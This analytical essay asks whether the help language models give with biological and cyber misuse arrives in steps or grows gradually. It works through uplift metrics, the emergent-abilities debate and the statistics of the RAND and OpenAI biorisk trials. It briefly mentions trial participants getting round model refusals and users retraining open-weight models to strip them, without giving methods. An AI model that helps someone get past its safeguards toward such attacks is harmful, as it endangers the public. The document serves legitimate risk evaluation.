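# Does help with misuse from language models arrive in steps or grow gradually?

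## What uplift means and what a step in it would look like

People who want to cause serious harm, above all with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks, can ask large language models for help. Researchers use *uplift* to mean how much a model increases a person's ability to reach a goal, compared with the same person working without it. One account is that uplift stays near zero until models pass some level of skill, such as expert troubleshooting, and then rises quickly. The other is that every generation of models adds some. Older models, including those anybody can download, may give practically no help with the hardest goals if uplift arrives in a step, but they already give some if it grows gradually.

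### Measuring the help

Leading AI organisations define "uplift" in contradictory ways, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposal for common standards. OpenAI, for example, has used it for changes in a model's own performance from version to version, with no human involved. That usage would prejudge the question, because a model can improve a lot without anybody achieving more with it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) use a narrower sense, counting only the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow.

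Uplift is what a source of help adds to what a person already has. Suppose a beginner's car engine will not start, and she has the workshop manual and a free afternoon. She may or may not get it running on her own. If a patient mechanic helps her over the phone, the uplift is what the call adds, and the manual's help does not count because she already had it. Even if the mechanic knows nothing beyond what is in the manual, he may help a lot, because she can describe the noise the engine makes and he can suggest what to try next. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), an essay from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, draws the same contrast, pointing out that a website cannot help in real time when someone gets stuck.

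In a trial, an *internet-only control* takes the place of the manual. Experimenters randomly assign some participants to a group that may use a language model, and the rest to a control group that may use search engines and public sources but no language model. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reports an early trial in which OpenAI used this design to test GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. The comparison becomes less reliable if people in the control group use a language model anyway, which is easy now that they have chatbots on their phones.

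The manual also changes from year to year. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes two ways to handle this. A developer can compare the model with today's public tools or with those of a fixed earlier year. If the baseline is today's tools, measured uplift can stay flat while people with models become steadily more capable, because the public tools are improving too. Detecting a jump in uplift therefore requires a fixed baseline, even though it gradually stops reflecting the alternatives people actually have.

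*Absolute uplift* is the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it, in percentage points. *Relative uplift* is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. If 10 of 100 beginners fix the engine with the manual and 30 of 100 fix it with the mechanic, absolute uplift is 20 points and relative uplift is threefold.

The two measures can rank the same cases in opposite order. Righetti (2025) bases the risk model in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* largely on subjective estimates. He assumes that a capable AI coach would raise the share of laboratory biologists with doctorates who could synthesise a virus from about 20% to 40%, and the share of science and engineering graduates from about 1% to 11%. The biologists gain more percentage points (20 against 10), but the graduates' share rises by a larger multiple (elevenfold against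 twofold).

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, partly because it carries over between tasks with different scoring. When nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite, and they treat that as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. I would be careful with that interpretation in small trials, because an infinite ratio may only mean that the control group was small. If none of 20 control participants succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%.

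Whether help appears to arrive in steps also depends on what counts as success. Our beginner might name every part, choose the right tools and describe the repair in the right order, but still not get the engine to run. *End-to-end success* means completing every stage. Because the chances of success at the separate stages multiply, the end-to-end rate can be far lower than the scores for individual stages. Anthropic similarly distinguishes between answering quiz questions, drafting a written plan and working in a laboratory, where tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to write down) may matter. A scoring scheme that gives partial credit will tend to show a smoother rise than one based only on whether the engine runs.

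### Four shapes

The invented figures below give the absolute uplift, in percentage points, that each of five successive model generations provides on the same hard task. The generations are evenly spaced in capability, and 5% of participants complete the task without a model.

| Shape | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight rise | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 40 |
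| Steepening curve | 1 | 3 | 8 | 19 | 40 |
| Single jump | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Staircase | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

All four curves end at the same uplift, so a trial of the newest model alone would not distinguish them. They differ on the model from two generations ago. On the straight rise, that model gives 24 points, three fifths of the current uplift, so anyone worried about the newest model should already worry about the older one. On the steepening curve, it gives a fifth, which is still real help but small compared with what later models added.

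On the single jump, the model two generations back gives nothing. Once a sixth model arrives, though, the model two generations back is the fourth, which gives all 40 points. So "old models are harmless" could be true one year and false the next without any old model changing. The staircase gives half here, and in general the answer depends on where the steps fall. An old model may be on the same step as the current one, in which case its age is no reason to think it safer.

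A *stepwise rise* means that uplift stays near zero over a range of capability and then grows sharply over a narrow one, as in the single jump. A *gradual rise* means that each gain in capability adds some uplift and no narrow range accounts for most of it, as on the straight line. The steepening curve doesn't fit neatly into either category, because every generation adds something but more than half of the total comes with the last one. Much of the disagreement about steps may be about curves like this.

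*A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism* offers an argument for the gradual view. It treats capability as a matter of how many resources a task takes, instead of as a yes-or-no property. On this view, a model helps a terrorist if it reduces the resources he needs, even if, as sceptics point out, he could eventually do the same thing with a scholarly search engine.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes uplift in a way that allows for both gradual growth and steps. Each actor climbs a ladder towards a gate, the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible for that actor. The rungs are expertise, money, equipment and access, and AI can add missing ones. An actor may gain rungs one at a time, but the outcome becomes feasible only at the gate.

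Whether uplift arrives in steps also depends on what people can already do. A *novice*, meaning someone with little or no training in the field, may lack most of the skills a task requires, while an expert may lack one. Suppose each person succeeds only once a model's help passes some threshold. If that threshold varies widely from person to person, the share who succeed will rise smoothly as models improve, but if everyone lacks the same skill, the share will jump when a model supplies it. Sudden gains for individuals can therefore add up to a gradual rise across a population, and a trial that recruits very similar beginners is more likely to find a jump than society at large is to experience one.

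### Skill, success and harm

People often confuse three questions: whether a model's skill jumps, whether a user's success jumps, and whether expected harm jumps. A jump in one does not necessarily mean a jump in the others.

A model might suddenly reach expert level while a novice using it still cannot do the practical work. A gap like this motivated the trial behind *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. By early 2025, AI systems had begun to beat biology experts on benchmarks, but it was unclear whether a novice could use one to do laboratory tasks otherwise out of reach. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a related split for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The model it tested passed the study's bar for expert-level instruction in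 every domain. Uplift nevertheless varied widely, in ways a single score would have hidden. Radiological risk was the most concerning and biological risk the least. In the chemical domain, the study detected no gain in scientific accuracy, but one measure of operational help came close to its threshold.

Conversely, beginners' success rate can jump even while a model improves smoothly, if the model becomes able to answer the one question on which they always got stuck.

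Expected harm brings in more factors. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write it as a product for each route to harm:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Uplift acts most directly on the middle term. If almost nobody tries, a large jump in the chance of success produces a small change in harm, and there is evidence that few do try. Few people have both the skill and the wish to kill. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet attacks remain extremely rare.

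The number of people able to cause harm could grow greatly once models help those without the skill. A commenter on the forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* illustrated this with a made-up rate. If one person in a million wants to kill millions, 300 million Americans include 300 such people, while 200,000 biology PhDs include 0.2. The reply was that timing matters, and that uplift for experts is a leading indicator. Both can be right, in which case harm might rise first through a few experts and later, perhaps much faster, through many novices.

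Righetti models the whole chain from AI assistance to expected deaths. In his scenario, AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise a complex virus, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He keeps the deaths per epidemic fixed but assumes that the share of graduates who would attempt an attack doubles, from about 0.03 to 0.06 per million. The 90% range for the higher probability runs from 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals the central estimate without AI. Six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong records gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. The multiplication is sound enough, but people will disagree about the inputs, few of which come from trials.

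Easy misuse, such as spam and phishing, needs far less capability than the goals at issue here, but it can account for most of the total harm. In an illustrative calculation, Anterola and colleagues attribute about 73% of AI-enabled cyber harm to commodity attacks, though they call that dominance a modelling choice.

### What would tell the shapes apart

The obvious test is to give the same task to the same kind of users, score it the same way, and repeat it across several model generations. The control group should have the same public tools each time. Two generations are too few, since a straight line fits any two points, and even with three, a step between them could easily be missed.

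In practice, both the models and the people using them change between trials. Vaccaro and colleagues note that large human trials take months to plan, run and analyse, while models advance from week to week. Participants also become more practised with AI, so a later group may do better with an identical model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore asks experimenters to fix the model version, watch for unapproved model use, and treat a single trial as evidence about one configuration. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend a run in which the model attempts the task alone, which shows whether a jump came from the model's skill or from the way people used it.

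Vaccaro and colleagues advise making a trial large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of safety concern, and they give a fivefold gain as an example. If 5% of the control group succeeds, detecting that gain takes roughly 76 people per group. At generation 3 in the table, a trial of this size would almost certainly detect the straight rise, where success goes from 5% to 29%, but more often than not it would miss the steepening curve, where success goes from 5% to 13%. A null result would therefore count against a straight rise, but it wouldn't show whether uplift is still at zero before a step or has already begun to climb.

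Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from a weighted sum of benchmark scores and using human trials only for spot checks. This would be much cheaper, but the forecast would rise in a nearly straight line unless the benchmark scores themselves jumped, so it would be least reliable just before a step.

Whether uplift appears to arrive in steps also depends on the horizontal axis. Release dates are a poor stand-in for capability, because one generation of models may bring a much larger improvement than the next, and a large improvement in the model then looks like a step in uplift. A benchmark that has nearly topped out can also mislead, because it makes a gradual rise look like a sudden jump at the right-hand edge of the plot.

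### Why public weights raise the stakes

A model's *weights* are the numbers that make it work. When a developer publishes them, anyone can copy the model and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall it. Users can also retrain it to remove its refusals. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, says that misuse of such models is harder to prevent and trace. Anterola and colleagues account for this with an exposure multiplier, which is 1 for a model that the public reaches through the developer's own service and may be higher for one with public weights. They acknowledge that their values are guesses, but the multiplier matters for the third question above because it means that expected harm can jump on the day of a release even if nobody's skill does.

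The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its November update, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If uplift rises steadily, much of the help that today's models can give is already permanently public, and restrictions on the newest models withhold only the rest. If uplift comes in a single step that open-weight models have not reached, restrictions can still withhold nearly all of it until someone publishes the weights of a model past that step. Developers would need to find the step before publishing such a model, because published weights cannot be recalled.

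A model can also become more capable after it is published. Vaccaro and colleagues list retraining for a special purpose, better supporting software and more computing time per answer among the things that can increase uplift. A model released safely below a step could therefore cross it later, when other people modify it or use it in new ways.

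## How small gains at each stage can produce a jump in completion

In 2022 and 2023, AI researchers argued over whether language models acquire skills suddenly as they get larger. The argument depended on the difference between getting most of a task right and getting all of it right. That difference matters just as much when a person does the task with a model's help, although the researchers studied what models could do alone, did not consider harm, and used models that are now long out of date.

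### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. In one of their examples, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. The score jumped well above chance at 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump at 68 billion.

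Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring produced many of these jumps. If a sum has a five-digit answer, a model that gets each digit right half the time averages 2.5 correct digits but gets the whole answer right only 3% of the time. At 70% per digit, it averages 3.5 correct digits and gets 17% of answers fully right. At 90%, the figures are 4.5 digits and 59%. Steady progress on digits can therefore look like a jump when only fully correct answers count.

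"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports arithmetic tests on four GPT-3 models, the largest 500 times the size of the smallest. When answers were scored by how close they were to the correct one, instead of as right or wrong, the same outputs showed smooth improvement as models got larger. With more test questions, even the smallest model got more sums fully right than expected by chance. The earlier scores of zero were partly due to short tests, since 100 questions cannot reliably detect a success rate of one in a thousand.

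The pattern extended beyond arithmetic to BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks, where over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Schaeffer and colleagues also created a jump on purpose. They took image classifiers that improved steadily with size and gave credit only when a classifier labelled a whole set of images correctly. The resulting curve resembled the published curves for emergent abilities.

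Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching can disguise small compounding gains as emergence. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that a continuous measure of error improved in small models even while their scores were still near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice rather than a string of digits that must all be right. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple-choice marking can also produce a jump, because a model gets no credit until the right option becomes its top choice, even if the probability it gives that option has been rising steadily. When they rescored LaMDA with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer, the jumps disappeared.

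Later work left the question open. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used the Brier score, a continuous measure, to test snapshots of models taken during training on two large multiple-choice exams. Performance on both still rose sharply only after the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes on continuous measures. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that models switched abruptly between ways of generalising during training, even under probability-based scoring, although results on ten common datasets stayed stable.

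*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It is still unclear which of the others reflect a real change inside the model. So reports of "emergence" don't prove that dangerous skills must arrive suddenly, nor does the 2023 reply prove that they can't. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves said they were not ruling out real emergent abilities.

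A sudden rise may also be predictable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a method that measures very small success rates precisely enough for researchers to use smaller models to forecast a larger model's chance of solving a task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for internal signs of progress that change before the visible jump. In a human trial, the nearest equivalent would be to check whether participants complete more stages before any of them finishes the whole task.

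A researcher can replace a benchmark's all-or-nothing scoring with another rule, but a beginner fixing a real engine who gets nine of ten repairs right still can't start it. For her the jump in completion is real, even if everything underlying it improved smoothly.

### Ten stages in a row

Suppose a task has *n* stages, a person must pass all of them, and she passes each with probability *p* regardless of how the others went. Her chance of passing the first two is *p* × *p*, and each further stage multiplies the result by *p* again:

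completion = *p*ⁿ

For ten stages, equal gains in *p* have very unequal effects.

| Chance of passing each stage | Chance of completing all ten | Points gained on the row above | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | – | – |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 7.9 | 3.8 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 24.1 | 3.2 |

A small improvement Δ in *p* adds about *n* × *p*ⁿ⁻¹ × Δ to the completion rate, so the absolute gain is largest when *p* is already high. As a fraction of the existing completion rate, the gain is about *n* × Δ / *p*, which is largest when *p* is low.

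Suppose that a beginner passes each stage half the time on her own, 70% of the time with an old model and 90% of the time with a new one. The old model raises her chance of completing all ten stages from 0.1% to 2.8%. That is an absolute uplift of less than 3 percentage points, about a thirteenth of what the new model gives, but a relative uplift of nearly thirtyfold. It would be equally fair to call this practically no uplift or partial help with a very hard goal. People who disagree about whether old models are dangerous may agree on every number, but some may be judging by absolute uplift and others by relative uplift.

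Which column matters more depends partly on how many people try. If ten people attempt the task with the old model, all ten will most likely fail. If 1,000 attempt it with that model, about 28 succeed, compared with one before. A trial is much closer to the first case. With 20 participants using the old model, there is a 56% chance that nobody finishes, so the experimenters would probably report no completions. The short test has the same problem, with too few sums instead of too few people.

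The curve is continuous, but over much of its length it resembles a stepwise rise. Completion stays below 3% until *p* reaches 0.7, and it climbs from 10% to 90% as *p* goes from 0.79 to 0.99. In longer chains, that climb happens over a narrower range of *p*. With three stages it runs from 0.46 to 0.97, and with thirty it starts only at 0.93. Real tasks can be this long. One simulated network attack that evaluators use has 32 steps.

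However, *p* is not the same thing as model capability. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 might take one generation of models, and going from 0.9 to 0.99 might take three. In their mathematical illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that a model's loss on each token (a piece of text, such as a digit) falls as a power of its size *N*. This gives

*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), with α negative.

Requiring *L* correct tokens multiplies the exponent by *L*. On a logarithmic scale of model size, this shifts the whole curve to the right without making it steeper. Under this assumption, models master a long task later than a short one, but no more suddenly. The assumption may well fail for people working with models, but it shows how completion can rise steeply with *p* without rising steeply across model generations.

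### Bottlenecks and second tries

Real stages are rarely equally hard. Suppose that nine of the ten stages succeed 99% of the time and the tenth only 5% of the time. The chance of completing all ten is then 0.99⁹ × 0.05, or about 4.6%. Perfecting the nine easy stages would raise it only to 5%, while raising the hard stage's success rate from 5% to 50% would raise it to about 46%.

The average score per stage in this example is about 90%. An evaluator who saw only that average and assumed equal stages would predict that about a third of people finish, which is more than seven times the actual share. A model can therefore do very well on most of a task and still provide almost no uplift. Sceptics usually make this point about chatbots and biological weapons.

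*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) applies this way of thinking to biological attacks. It divides an attack into six steps, each with its own probability of success, and compares each scenario with and without the attacker using AI. It tentatively rates success as likely at the early, informational steps and unlikely at the hands-on laboratory steps, so AI help with laboratory work would matter more. The paper relies on expert judgement because the data to replace these ratings with numbers did not exist.

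With one severe bottleneck, completion rises in direct proportion to success at that stage, without the steepening produced by ten equal stages. Uplift is then gradual or sudden depending on how models' help with the hard stage improves. Predicting which will happen requires evidence about that particular stage, not just this arithmetic.

Two bottlenecks behave differently. If eight stages each have a 0.99 chance of success and two each have a 0.05 chance, the completion rate is about 0.2%. A model that raises one of the hard stages to 0.99 brings completion to 4.6%, and a later model that does the same for the other brings it to 90%. Each model solves one of two equally hard problems and multiplies the chance of completion by about 20, but the increase measured in a trial would be about 4 percentage points for the first and 86 for the second. Public access to the first model could still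 matter a great deal, because someone who can get past the other hard stage another way, such as by hiring an expert, needs only the help that model provides.

People also get more than one try. If a person passes a stage 70% of the time and can repeat it once after a failure, her chance of passing it rises to 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.91. Over ten stages, that raises her chance of completion from 2.8% to about 39%, even though she is no more likely to pass any stage on the first try. A third try at each stage would raise it to 76%.

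She has to notice the failure, though. If she notices only half of her failures when they happen, her chance of completing the task is about 11%. If she never notices until the end and has to start over, two attempts at the whole task give her a 5.6% chance. Troubleshooting, which includes working out that something has failed and what to change, might matter more than its place as one skill among many suggests, partly because it affects every stage.

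Retries use up time, money and materials. The calculation also assumes that the second try's chance of success doesn't depend on why the first one failed. A beginner who failed because she misunderstood the instructions will fail again in the same way unless someone corrects her. A model that corrects her could make the second try useful.

### Averaging over people

The calculations so far cover one person or many identical people. Suppose instead that 100 people have skill scores from 0 to 9, with ten people at each score, and that each person completes the task only when their skill and the model's help add up to at least 10. As the help increases, each person jumps from certain failure to certain success. The table shows the share of the whole group who succeed, and the share of beginners with scores of 2 or 3 who do.

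| Model's help | Whole group | Beginners only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 0% |
| 8 | 80% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

If a trial reported only the average for the whole group, the results would follow a straight line and the individual thresholds would be hidden. Reporting results separately by prior skill would reveal those thresholds but leave fewer people in each comparison.

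The line is straight only because the skills are evenly spread. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020), which models who is most likely to cause a biological catastrophe, assumes a far more uneven distribution. It describes each potential attacker by a single quantity, power, and assumes this follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. Halving the power a task requires therefore always multiplies the number of capable people by the same factor. If that factor is four, ten capable people become 40, then 160, then 640. Every improvement in language models enlarges the pool, but later improvements add far more people than earlier ones.

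### Where the simple chain goes wrong

The formula assumes that success at one stage is independent of success at the others. Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that this is untrue even for the digits of a sum, though the approximation reproduced the shape of the published curves. The assumption is probably less accurate for people, because someone careful at one stage tends to be careful at the others. Suppose half of a group passes each of ten stages 50% of the time and the other half 90% of the time. Applying the formula to the 70% average gives a completion rate of 2.8%, but the group's actual rate is 17.5%, and nearly all the completions come from the better half.

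If the same 70% of people passed every stage, completion would be 70%. But success at one stage can also make failure at a later one more likely, for instance when a person spends most of her budget fixing problems at an early stage and has too little left for a later one. Stage scores alone therefore leave a wide range of possible completion rates, and an evaluator needs to follow the same people through the whole task to narrow it.

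The number of stages can also change. *Who Should We Fear More* models an actor who must pass *N* independent steps. The chance of passing each step follows an S-shaped curve, low for weak actors and high for powerful ones. With many steps, the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak actors far outnumber powerful ones. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

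Suppose 100 weak actors each pass any given step half the time, and one strong actor passes 95% of the time. With ten steps, the expected number of successes is 0.1 for the weak actors combined and 0.6 for the strong one. With five steps, it is 3.1 for the weak actors and 0.8 for the strong one. A model that makes some steps unnecessary could therefore change who the main threat is without making anyone better at the remaining steps. Helping actors do each step better can have nearly the same effect as removing steps, because passing two steps with a 70% chance at each is about as likely as passing one with a 50% chance.

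*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* used the same number of steps with and without AI, on the grounds that AI tools could not yet reliably replace a step or remove the need for a later one. That judgement was about the tools of early 2024, so anyone using the paper's risk model today would have to check it again.

Sandberg and Nelson also find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors the most. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that for a new biological threat with global reach, one late step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones. He thinks AI doesn't make that step easier, because it requires data from the outside world that reasoning can't supply. If he is right, models could make success at every earlier step almost certain and barely change the chance of such an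 attack. But his figures come from a theoretical argument, not measurements, and they concern only the most ambitious attacks. An attacker who wanted to use something already known, or to harm fewer people, might not face that step.

A bottleneck also limits people only if they can't go around it. Suppose there is an alternative to the route with the 5% stage, and it has twelve stages, each with a 90% chance of success. This longer route succeeds 28% of the time, about six times as often as the shorter one. A person who knew only the short route would be much more likely to succeed if she learned of the longer route from a model, even if the model didn't help her with any of the stages. An evaluator who tested that model only on the short route would record no uplift.

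## Controlled trials with the models of 2023 and 2024

In January 2024, OpenAI and the American research institute RAND each published a trial that compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. The participants planned biological attacks or answered research questions about them. Neither trial found a statistically significant difference, and some press coverage treated this as reassuring. A study from March 2025 tested two models from late 2024 and proposed that models pass through distinct stages. All of these models are now several generations old, so the results are direct evidence of how much help those models gave but a poor guide to current systems.

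### RAND's planning exercise

For the RAND trial, described in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) recruited 12 teams of three researchers to play attackers. They wrote four scenarios and gave each one to three teams. One team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two language models available in summer 2023, labelled A and B in the report. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member.

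Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). A plan's overall viability was the square root of the product of its biology and security scores, so a plan with scores of 9 and 1 got a 3 instead of the ordinary average of 5. This scoring partly resembles a test of end-to-end success, because strength in one area can't make up for failure in the other.

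Plans written with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for plans written without one. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.22 points 64% of the time (p = 0.64), and researchers usually call a result significant only when that figure is below 5%. Teams with model A scored slightly higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with model B scored somewhat lower, but neither difference was significant. The experts judged none of the plans good enough for an effective attack.

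The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for the models' effect of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the trial gives fairly good evidence against a gain of two points. It can't rule out a gain of half a point, although zero gain fits the scores better. Mouton and colleagues say that their sample could have detected a change of about one point, and that detecting a change of 0.22 points would have taken ten times as many teams. That may be too few, because the detectable difference shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, and the usual rule gives a figure nearer twenty times as many.

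Much of the noise in the scores came from differences between the teams. Mouton and colleagues added three more teams to one scenario. Two of these had almost no background in biology or language models, and they came last and third from last among all 15, even though they had a model. The third, whose members were skilled at getting round a model's refusals, came first. But it did so mainly because its members read scientific papers carefully, and its plan did not go through the expert group discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. The researchers concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a model.

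Refusals make the result harder to interpret. Model A declined many detailed questions, and its users often went back to ordinary search. Model B answered more freely, but users had to check its claims, which took time. One team with model B said it had the information it needed, but received the lowest score of the original 12. Mouton and colleagues didn't test models without safeguards, so the trial is weak evidence about open-weight models, whose users can remove the refusals.

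The report concludes that attack planning was beyond the "capability frontier" of the models available that summer, but states that the researchers didn't measure how far beyond. The next models might have been capable of it, or it might have stayed out of reach for good.

Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected to the stronger claim, made alongside the report, that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. The trial had examined only the writing of plans. Walsh thought OpenAI's summary of its own trial might also be overstated.

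### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students individually over hours, instead of in teams over weeks. The experts had doctorates in biology and laboratory experience, while the students had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each cohort had GPT-4 as well as the internet, which made four groups of 25. Everyone answered five research questions, one for each stage from the first idea to the release of a biological agent. Specialists who didn't know which participants had used the model graded the answers on ten-point scales.

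| Cohort | Mean gain in accuracy with GPT-4 | Mean gain in completeness with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | 0.25 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was significant under OpenAI's analysis, and OpenAI called them "at most a mild uplift". The gains in completeness may partly reflect how much models write, because a person who finds a detail online doesn't always record it.

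Experts may benefit more than beginners, but the table does not establish this because the two cohorts used different versions of the model. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get past its refusals. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had intended. On two of the five tasks, students with the model did about as well as experts without it.

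The grading partly reflected how failures compound in long tasks, because a participant who missed a basic step got no credit for the more advanced steps that depended on it. But OpenAI based each of the five tasks on a different biological agent so that nobody could combine the answers into one plan. The trial therefore couldn't measure success across the whole chain, and it involved no laboratory work. Sessions lasted at most five hours, and most participants finished in about three. Anthropic later gave participants up to two days in its own planning trials, and a larger trial in 2025 had novices work in a laboratory.

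### Marcus's rereading

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued soon afterwards that OpenAI's data were more worrying than its summary suggested. He objected first to how OpenAI had tested for significance. If researchers make 20 comparisons and there is no real effect, on average one will come out significant at the 5% level by chance. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two cohorts, so correcting for all 50 combinations would require a p-value below 0.001, which is very hard to reach with 25 people in a group.

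Marcus thought the correction was out of place because the trial had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. It also says that for this kind of risk, missing a real effect may be much worse than raising a false alarm. That is a good reason not to use such a strict correction, and Marcus seems to be right here. He also asked for a larger trial with a single test registered in advance. That would be more convincing than any reanalysis, since people can usually find a favourable test once they have seen the data.

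Marcus's next argument is weaker because it treats the five tasks as independent. Experts with the model did better on all five, and he compared this to five coin flips all coming up tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the same people did all five tasks. If the random assignment happened to put slightly better biologists in the model group, that group would tend to do better on every task, so the probability of it doing better on all five by luck is higher than 1 in 32.

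OpenAI had treated an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as a level of concern and counted how many people reached it. The most striking figure in Marcus's essay is that, by his reading of OpenAI's table, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached this score on the fourth of the five tasks, compared with 1 of the 25 without the model. That is an absolute uplift of 12 percentage points and a fourfold relative uplift.

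Fisher's exact test shows how easily luck could produce such a split. Suppose the model makes no difference, so that the same five experts would have reached the cut-off whichever group they were in. The only question is then how the random assignment divided them. Out of all the ways to choose five people from 50, the share with exactly four in the model group is

C(25,4) × C(25,1) / C(50,5) = 12,650 × 25 / 2,118,760 ≈ 0.149

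where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. The share with all five in the model group is about 0.025. Together these make 0.174, and counting equally lopsided splits in the other direction doubles it to a p-value of about 0.35. So even if GPT-4 had been useless, a split this uneven would turn up in about one trial in three. OpenAI used a related test, Barnard's, and also found no significant difference on any task.

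### What a null result can rule out

The same counts are just as consistent with substantial help. A standard 95% confidence interval for the absolute uplift runs from about −6 to +31 percentage points. This exact split is about three times as likely if the true rates are 16% and 4% as if both are 10%. That comparison overstates the evidence for uplift, because the 16% and 4% come from the data and because Marcus singled out one task of five after seeing the results. Still, the evidence leans slightly towards some help, which the phrase "not significant" can obscure.

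The table shows what a trial of this size would have found under different assumptions. In every case, 4% of experts reach the cut-off without the model, each group has 25 people, and the researchers apply Fisher's test at the usual 5% level.

| True share reaching the cut-off with the model | Absolute uplift (points) | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | almost none |
| 8% | 4 | under 1% |
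| 16% | 12 | about 11% |
| 32% | 28 | about 67% |

Statisticians call the last column the trial's *power*. If GPT-4 really had made experts four times as likely to reach the cut-off, about nine in ten trials like this one would have missed it. Researchers would need roughly 110 experts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, and about 600 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a doubling from 4% to 8%.

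With 25 people per group, a null result was likely whether uplift was still at zero or had begun to rise slowly, so it is very weak evidence on whether uplift arrives in steps or grows gradually. It counts against a large effect, such as GPT-4 helping a third of experts over the cut-off, but few people on either side claimed one that large.

To show that a model gives no meaningful help, researchers would first have to decide how small an uplift is too small to matter, then run a trial precise enough to rule out anything larger. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, made a similar point about the OpenAI trial to California legislators. In *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse* (2025), he noted that the trial had found neither a significant increase nor significant evidence of equivalence. OpenAI did not know how large a gain would be dangerous.

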